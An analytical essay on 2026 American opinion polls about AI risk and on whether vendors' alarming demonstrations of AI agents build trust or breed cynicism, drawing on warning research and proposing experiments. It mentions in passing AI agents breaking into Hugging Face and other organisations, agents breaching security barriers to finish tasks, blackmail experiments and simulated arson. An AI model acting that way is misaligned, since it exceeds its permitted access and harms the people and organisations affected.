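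The difference between 27% and 63% does not show that fear more than doubled over the summer. A person who sees a 10% chance of extinction could call the risk moderate without thinking extinction likely. The same person could tell Quinnipiac that they were somewhat concerned, and so count towards its 73%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) claims more than Politico's figures support. The poll asked how large the risk was, not how frightened people were, and the article did not compare the answers with an earlier poll.

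Poll results also depend on the answers people can choose from. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 53% in Quinnipiac's September poll. Gallup offered "equal amounts of harm and good" as an answer, and 52% chose it. Gallup also asked about society in general, while Quinnipiac asked about people's daily lives.

Answers to some poll questions that seem to be about dangerous AI also reflect other worries. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story about a poll by the AP and the research organisation NORC, quoted a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He could agree that AI was developing too fast without having heard of an agent breaking into a computer.

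CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asked more directly about agents and found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents doing it. A governance vendor's demonstration therefore usually addresses the less common concern, even after a summer of news about rogue agents.

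Jain also found that only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but didn't list it. The headline's "don't care" is unfair to them, since they may care about AI but put rent and health first. But people who rarely think about a subject probably don't hold firm opinions on it, so each vivid story they see might change their answers.

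### Before and after the summer incidents

In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 53% in September. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. If September's was similar, the margin on the change is about 4.7 points, so the share could have risen or fallen by a few points or stayed the same.

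A much bigger change came earlier, when the share rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The intrusions of 2026 can't explain that rise, because the public didn't yet know about them. Anthropic's blackmail experiments and its espionage report appeared during those months and may have contributed. But the share of people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose over the same period, from 56% to 70%, which is at least as good an explanation.

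The summer's news may have had an effect even though the figure has held steady since March. Few people have an agent in their daily lives, so someone could become much more afraid of agents without changing her answer. Quinnipiac reported no March results on human survival or AI leaders, so no one can tell whether the September figures on those questions had risen.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a better comparison because it surveyed mostly the same people twice. The share expecting AI to affect the United States negatively over the next ten years was 41.9% in February and March and 39.5% in June and July. Among the 1,241 people who took part both times, the average change was −1.4 points (95% interval −5.1 to +2.3). Getting an interval that narrow from two separate samples would have required roughly two-thirds more people.

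*Emergence World* came out in May, between the two rounds, and was widely covered in the press. If it made Americans more pessimistic about AI, the effect was either small or offset by something that pushed opinion the other way. The survey could detect a large shift, because opposition to building data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% over the same months. The survey is still weak evidence about the simulation's effect, since many respondents had probably never heard of it and the question was about the country's future.

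The table lists the 2026 polls in order. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, three days before Annenberg finished its second round.

| Poll | Date | People questioned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March and 16 June–19 July | 1,330, then 1,320 adults | 42%, then 40%, expected a negative effect on the country |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | 55% expected more harm than good in daily life |
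| Jain | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | 27% thought extinction from AI likely |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | American adults | Most worried that AI models would harm people on their own |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | American adults | 73% were concerned about human survival |
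| AP-NORC, in Fortune | Published 8 October | American adults | 64% thought AI was developing too fast |

In Gallup's yearly survey, the share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. Both changes were larger among adults under 30. The survey isn't in the table because a great deal besides the intrusions changed between the two years.

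By the time of the September polls, the intrusions had been in the news for two months, an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown the day before Politico's poll began. A poll taken that week measures their combined effect.

### Executives' warnings and a real intrusion

The research firm Engagious came closer to separating these influences by running dial tests with conservative and liberal men and women. In these tests, people turn a dial to show their reaction while they listen to a message. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of this research.

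In late July the script cited warnings from Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as the reason people should worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. It reported a "sizable persuasive effect", and the new message worked with both conservatives and liberals. Most participants hadn't heard of the intrusion, although it had been public for about a month, and many were horrified.

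Conservatives may have distrusted the executives' motives, or they may have found an event more convincing than a prediction. The test can't show which, because the new script changed both the source and the kind of evidence. A governance vendor's demonstration is an event of a sort, but people may also distrust the vendor's motives. Engagious didn't test a staged demonstration, so it is unclear whether people would react to one as they did to the intrusion or to the executives.

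The result is also uncertain, because focus groups are small and Engagious gave neither the number of participants nor their scores. It changed other parts of the script between rounds, dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber, saying instead that AI is dehumanising, and admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have made the second script more persuasive. Engagious was looking for a message that would build support for AI regulation, so it had reason to stop once it found one that worked. It didn't check whether the message gave people an accurate idea of the risk.

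The first round also showed that people favoured all six proposed policies, such as making companies report incidents, whether or not they worried about future disasters. The account of the intrusion made those disasters seem more plausible, but people already supported the rules.

### An hour with a persuasive speaker

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured people's estimates of the risk directly. Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In March 2026 he gave a short talk at Harvard about his book on the subject, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and questions from the audience. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event.

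Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity rose by six points, from about 51% to 57%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Most people, 54 of the 89, didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

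Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them. The newcomers also became much more confident in their answers after about an hour of discussion. This is a little worrying, because nobody knows the true probability, and greater confidence isn't evidence that their estimates became more accurate.

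The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and their estimates were high before Soares spoke. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median answer to a similar question was 5%, though the Harvard audience was also asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unhindered. The study had no comparison group, and Soares helped write it. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard what he thought. The study shows that a warning can shift a willing audience's views in one evening, but not how long the shift lasts or whether someone skimming a headline would react the same way.

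### How news and explanations affect trust in AI

People may be wary of AI before they hear any warning. In March and April 2024, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025, *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*) gave 1,491 American adults three short news items on language, medicine and dating. About half read about advances in AI and the rest about other scientific advances. Those who read about AI trusted the advances less than the others did, by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating.

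Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of stories. On dating, one group read about romantic relationships with chatbots and the other about the brain chemistry of love. Someone with nothing against AI could still doubt a chatbot's affection more than a finding about oxytocin. The researchers also didn't measure trust before people read the items, so they can't show that the news lowered it. The small gap in medicine, where the AI item described a program that detects cervical cancer, suggests that people are much less wary of AI when they can see how it is useful.

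*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. The difference came from a belief that AI science has unintended consequences. Politics and media habits predicted opinions of AI scientists less well than opinions of the other two groups.

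A demonstration in which an agent does something nobody intended fits that belief, so people may accept it readily. Their trust in the company that published it may depend on whether they see the company as the one that caught the problem or as part of the industry that caused it.

The closest thing to an experiment on AI warnings is *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, November 2026), a study of 500 Americans' trust in chatbots for health information. A comparison group of 116 saw only the usual small notice that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example of a bad answer. Everyone then looked at the same five chatbot conversations.

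| | Notice only | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use it (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The cards clearly reduced trust (*d* = −0.45), and cards about health risks reduced it more than cards about AI risks in general. Explaining how chatbots produce such errors may have reduced trust a little further, but the evidence was borderline.

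The researchers had expected the cards to make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, but the cards did not. The 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.35 to +0.07, which rules out all but a tiny improvement. A warning can therefore make people more wary of a technology without making them feel better able to judge it.

The study measured whether people felt able to judge, but didn't test whether they made better decisions. Someone who loses confidence after learning how often chatbots err may have become wiser. People also didn't seem to reject chatbots wholesale. The cards made them less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help with a disability, but hardly changed which they preferred for companionship.

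People who knew more about AI gained some confidence from the cards, while those who knew less mainly lost trust. This finding needs to be replicated, because the test of knowledge had only two questions and the result was one of 15 such comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and none of the effects were real, the chance of at least one looking significant would still be 54%.

Zhou and colleagues measured trust in the technology, and their cards did not promote a product. A study of vendors' demonstrations would also have to measure trust in whoever gives the warning.

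### The missing experiment

No known experiment has shown people a governance vendor's demonstration and varied who published it. A good experiment would use a real agent. Researchers could give it 1,000 office tasks, count how often it leaked confidential data, and write a short report about one leak. They would then produce eight versions of the report by changing three things.

- The publisher is either a governance vendor or a university.
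- The report either recommends a monitoring product or doesn't.
- The report either states how many of the 1,000 runs failed or leaves the number out.

Including a product in the report offers readers a remedy, which should make the report more persuasive, but it also reveals a motive, which should make it less persuasive. To separate these effects, the versions without a product should recommend a free step that works equally well, such as denying the agent access to customer records.

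Participants would then estimate how often the agent fails. If half of them had just read the failure rate, that half's answers would only reflect memory. The researchers should therefore ask about a second set of tasks, whose failure rate they had measured but not revealed. They should also score each estimate by its ratio to the true rate, because a guess of 0.2% when the true rate is 2% is off by less than two percentage points but too low by a factor of ten.

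Participants would then rate the publisher's honesty and competence, say whether they would buy the product, and choose whether to sign up for a trial. Finally, they would judge several other warnings from different publishers, half of them sound and half unsound, to measure how well they can tell the two apart.

The experiment would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

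*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. If *d* is 0.1, that comes to about 1,570 per group. It is reasonable to plan for a difference that small. Fear appeals had average effects of only about 0.3, usually in comparison with no message or a much milder one, and two versions of the same report should differ less than that.

The most interesting questions require even more participants. Suppose that stating the failure rate increases trust in the vendor by 0.2 standard deviations but trust in the university by only 0.1. The difference between those effects, 0.1, is called an interaction, and it would show that openness helps a seller more than a university. To estimate it, researchers have to compare four averages instead of two, each based on a quarter of the participants instead of half. This quadruples the variance of the estimate, so they need four times as many participants for the same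 precision.

| Size of the effect (*d*) | People needed to compare two groups | People needed to detect an interaction of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 126 | 504 |
| 0.2 | 786 | 3,140 |
| 0.1 | 3,140 | 12,560 |

Detecting an interaction of 0.1 in a two-by-two design therefore takes about 12,500 people in total. The third feature does not increase this number, because every participant helps to estimate every pair of features. With 12,560 people, each of the eight versions would have 1,570 readers, enough to detect a difference of 0.1 between any two versions. Another 1,570 people could read something unrelated, to measure the report's effect compared with no report.

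This is expensive for a psychology experiment but cheap compared with many other kinds of research. Zhou and colleagues paid people $6 for an expected 30 minutes. At that rate, a ten-minute study of 14,130 people would cost about $28,000, plus the recruitment company's fees. Asking people the same questions before and after they read the report could reduce the number needed. In the Annenberg survey, people's expectations about AI correlated at 0.64 between the two rounds. If the answers in this experiment were as closely related, adjusting for the first answer would cut the number needed from 12,560 to about 7,400. But the first set of questions might reveal what the study is about.

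Corporate buyers are much harder to recruit than the general public. An experiment on 685 chief information officers, as many as Dataiku surveyed, could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.21 standard deviations between two versions of a report. A vendor with a long mailing list could run a better test by sending each version to a random half of the list and recording how many companies asked for a trial.

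## Whether repeated alarms make people cynical

If companies keep publishing frightening tests of AI agents, people might start to ignore even well-founded warnings, as the villagers do in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf.

Repeated alarms could make people cynical in several ways. People may learn from experience that a source's warnings seldom come true. They may grow so used to a repeated signal that they stop noticing it, which psychologists call habituation. Or they may stop trusting one company and then distrust others that have done nothing wrong. More accurate warnings would reduce false alarms but wouldn't prevent habituation, because people can stop noticing even a warning that is always right.

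### What false tornado warnings do

Tornado warnings are a good test of whether repeated false alarms make people cynical, because about three in four American ones are false. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). Between 1986 and 2004, other things being equal, a rise of one standard deviation in the ratio went with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries. But casualty figures can't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

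For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people in 17 places within about a month of severe weather there and asked what they had done in response. People were less likely to have protected themselves in counties where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. The researchers estimated that the odds of taking any action were about 18% lower where that share was ten percentage points higher. However, everyone in a county has the same false alarm rate, so the study in effect compares 17 places, each of which had a different storm.

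In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no such effect. Their results rule out a fall of more than about 6% in the odds for the same ten-point difference. Respondents reported their reactions to past warnings from memory, so memory errors could have hidden an effect. On average, almost 90% of warnings in their counties were false, so the surveys provide little evidence about what happens when most warnings are right.

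Both studies found that people had little idea how often warnings were false. Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated 39% on average. People may still react to a false alarm they remember, but not always by ignoring the next warning. In the same surveys, 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% said it would make them more critical.

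Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024) had British participants play a ten-round game. In each round, participants saw the forecast chance of an extreme season and said how much they would pay for protection. The researchers designed the first nine rounds so that about 28% of warnings would be false for one group and 57% for another. In the last round, both groups received accurate forecasts.

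People who had experienced more false alarms paid less for protection after a warning. This cry-wolf effect was small compared with the effect of the forecast itself, and they still paid more when the stated chance of an extreme season was higher. A vendor that publishes its AI agents' failure rate may therefore influence even readers who are tired of its warnings.

Explaining the reasons for a warning may help too. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes that false alarms generally don't weaken people's response if they understand why the warning was issued. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) is less optimistic about hazards for which a high proportion of warnings are false alarms, but recommends openness to reduce scepticism.

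People who have lost confidence in a warning may check it instead of ignoring it. In Carnation, Washington, which has a history of false siren alarms, one resident told Nautilus she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Waiting could be fatal in a flood, but a company that takes a week to check a vendor's claims about agents will usually lose little and may avoid a bad purchase.

### When a demonstration counts as a false alarm

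A tornado warning is for a particular place and time, so forecasters can later say whether it was false. *Emergence World* showed that some agents would commit virtual arson under certain conditions, but it didn't predict real arson by any particular date. Its finding remains true even if no agent ever does it again. A demonstration becomes a false alarm only if the result wasn't genuine, or if the company also wrongly claims that the behaviour is common or imminent.

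The public may define false alarms more loosely. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, because someone was mistaken or lying. By analogy, one reader might dismiss *Emergence World* because she has never heard of an agent starting a real fire. Another might dismiss it after learning that the company gave the agents an arson tool. The lack of real fires isn't a flaw in a simulation, but giving the agents an arson tool is a real weakness in the test.

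People can't reliably judge the risk of rare failures from personal experience. Suppose an agent leaks confidential data once in 10,000 tasks. About 90% of people who give it 1,000 tasks will never see a leak. Many of them could reasonably conclude that warnings about leaks were exaggerated, even if the warnings were correct that leaks add up across millions of tasks.

A vendor could avoid this ambiguity by making a prediction that people can check. For example, it could predict that at least 5% of its new customers will find an agent leaking data within a year, then publish the result. Few vendors have much reason to do this, because a warning without a deadline can't be proven wrong.

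### Growing used to a warning

*How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (Schneier, 2015) described a brain-imaging study in which activity in people's visual processing centres dropped sharply after they had seen a security warning only twice. Changing the warning's appearance reduced the effect.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tested whether this changed what people did. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked phone apps from a store that the researchers secretly ran. The researchers told them to refuse any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as charging their credit card or selling their browsing data. At first the students refused 87% of these apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing appearance refused 76%.

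Because the apps were safe, students in both groups may have learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning, so this can't explain the 21-point gap between the groups. The students became less likely to act on the warning, but they hadn't become cynical about the danger. At the end, they rated their concern about the four permissions at 6 out of 7 on average.

Habituation is probably a smaller problem for demonstrations than for pop-up warnings. The students saw nearly five warnings a day, while most people read about a misbehaving agent much less often, and Vance and colleagues found that people's responses partly recovered after a day or more without warnings. Newspapers also prefer stories that seem new. The story about Emergence AI's burning towns in May had little in common with the one about its agents' strange dialect in September.

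Still, a reader who has seen many headlines about "rogue" agents may assume the next story contains nothing new. In an earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues describe, people saw the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its contents changed. The reader could similarly skip a story about a flaw in software her own company uses.

Employees at companies that have already bought agent monitoring may be most at risk of habituation, because they could see alerts every day, many of them about harmless actions. A frightening demonstration might persuade a company to buy a product whose alerts its staff then learn to ignore.

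### Whether distrust spreads to other sources

Tornado research can't show much about how distrust spreads from one source of warnings to another, because official American tornado warnings all come from the National Weather Service. Warnings about AI agents come from vendors, developers, universities and governments, so people could stop trusting one source and keep listening to the others.

Experiments by Hoes and colleagues provide some evidence that measures against misinformation can also make people doubt true information. Participants saw two Facebook posts, such as fact-checks or news items about misinformation, then judged unrelated true and false statements on a four-point scale. Among Americans, news items that didn't put misinformation in context lowered belief in false statements by 0.14 points and in true ones by 0.13. Fact-checks that named the person responsible lowered belief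 in false statements more, by 0.35 points, and in true ones slightly less, by 0.11.

These effects had all disappeared when the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later. Most of the measures had no effect on trust in institutions such as journalism and science, and in Hong Kong none had a statistically significant effect on belief. One brief message therefore doesn't seem to cause lasting cynicism, though the study can't show what months of such messages would do.

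These measures may be more like criticism of demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves. An article that dismisses AI warnings in general as marketing resembles the news items because it encourages doubt without helping readers decide which warnings deserve it, while one that explains what was wrong with a particular test is more like a fact-check. If the analogy holds, critics can do less harm by pointing out specific flaws.

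In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found that doubt about one article had little effect on people's broader views. They showed 3,861 British adults a news article about a proposal to pay everyone a basic income. Half the participants also saw a label stating that ChatGPT had written it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and made people less interested in the proposal. It didn't reduce support for the proposal or make people more worried about online misinformation in general.

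Research on the sleeper effect suggests that people can forget who gave a warning. If they do, distrust of one company might spread more easily to others, because a reader who remembers only that "some AI company" exaggerated can't tell which one to distrust. No known study has tested this with warnings about agents.

### Telling discernment from cynicism

The table below uses invented numbers to show how often people believe sound and unsound warnings before a year of alarming demonstrations, and in three possible outcomes afterwards. A judgement is correct if the person believes a sound warning or disbelieves an unsound one.

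| | Sound warnings believed | Unsound warnings believed | Discernment (percentage points) | Correct judgements if 80% of warnings are sound | Correct judgements if 20% are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 50% | 20 | 66% | 54% |
| After: more discerning | 75% | 25% | 50 | 75% | 75% |
| After: equally less trusting of both | 50% | 30% | 20 | 54% | 66% |
| After: cynical | 10% | 10% | 0 | 26% | 74% |

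If belief in sound and unsound warnings falls equally, people have not become better at telling them apart. They may still make fewer mistakes than before, but only if most of the warnings they hear are unsound. In that case, cynics who dismiss warnings without looking at any evidence do almost as well as people who can tell sound warnings from unsound ones.

The danger of cynicism depends on how many warnings are sound, which nobody has measured for AI agents, and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A company that believes an unsound warning may waste money on a monitoring product, while one that ignores a sound warning could expose every customer's records. If most warnings are unsound, cynics will usually be right and have little reason to change, even if the few sound warnings they ignore are the most important.

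### When later events seem to prove a warning right

Demonstrations could also gain credibility over time. Someone who dismissed Irregular's office test in March 2026 as contrived had good reason to reconsider in July, when the public learned that agents had broken into real organisations.

The intrusions supported some demonstrations much more than others. They made it more plausible that an agent would break through a security barrier to finish a task, but provided hardly any evidence that well-behaved agents learn crime from their neighbours, the main lesson Emergence AI drew from its simulated towns.

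A company that constantly warns about everything will eventually be right about something, so readers can judge its record fairly only if they also count the warnings that came to nothing. If a real incident makes people believe sound and unsound warnings more by the same amount, they are no better at telling the two apart than people who have come to doubt both equally.

The forecasting game suggests how this might happen. Participants who had often received no warning before extreme seasons later spent more on protection, whether or not they received a warning. After a warning, they also attended less to its stated probability, so they were more likely to overspend when the risk was low. After an unexpected break-in by an AI agent, a company could likewise start buying protection against minor risks.

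In polls, Americans' expectations of harm from AI barely changed between March and September, so there is no clear sign of growing indifference or alarm. But no known study has followed the same people through repeated demonstrations of misbehaving agents.

A study could distinguish habituation from distrust by showing one group a vendor's exaggerated demonstrations every two weeks for three months, while another group sees unrelated news. Everyone would then receive one well-founded warning, chosen at random from three versions: from the same vendor in its usual style, from that vendor in an unfamiliar style, or from a university in the unfamiliar style. If the first group responded less than the second only when the warning came in the vendor's usual style, habituation would be the likely cause. If the first group doubted the vendor in either style but still believed the university, they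 would have learned to distrust that vendor. If they also doubted the university, their distrust would have spread beyond the vendor.
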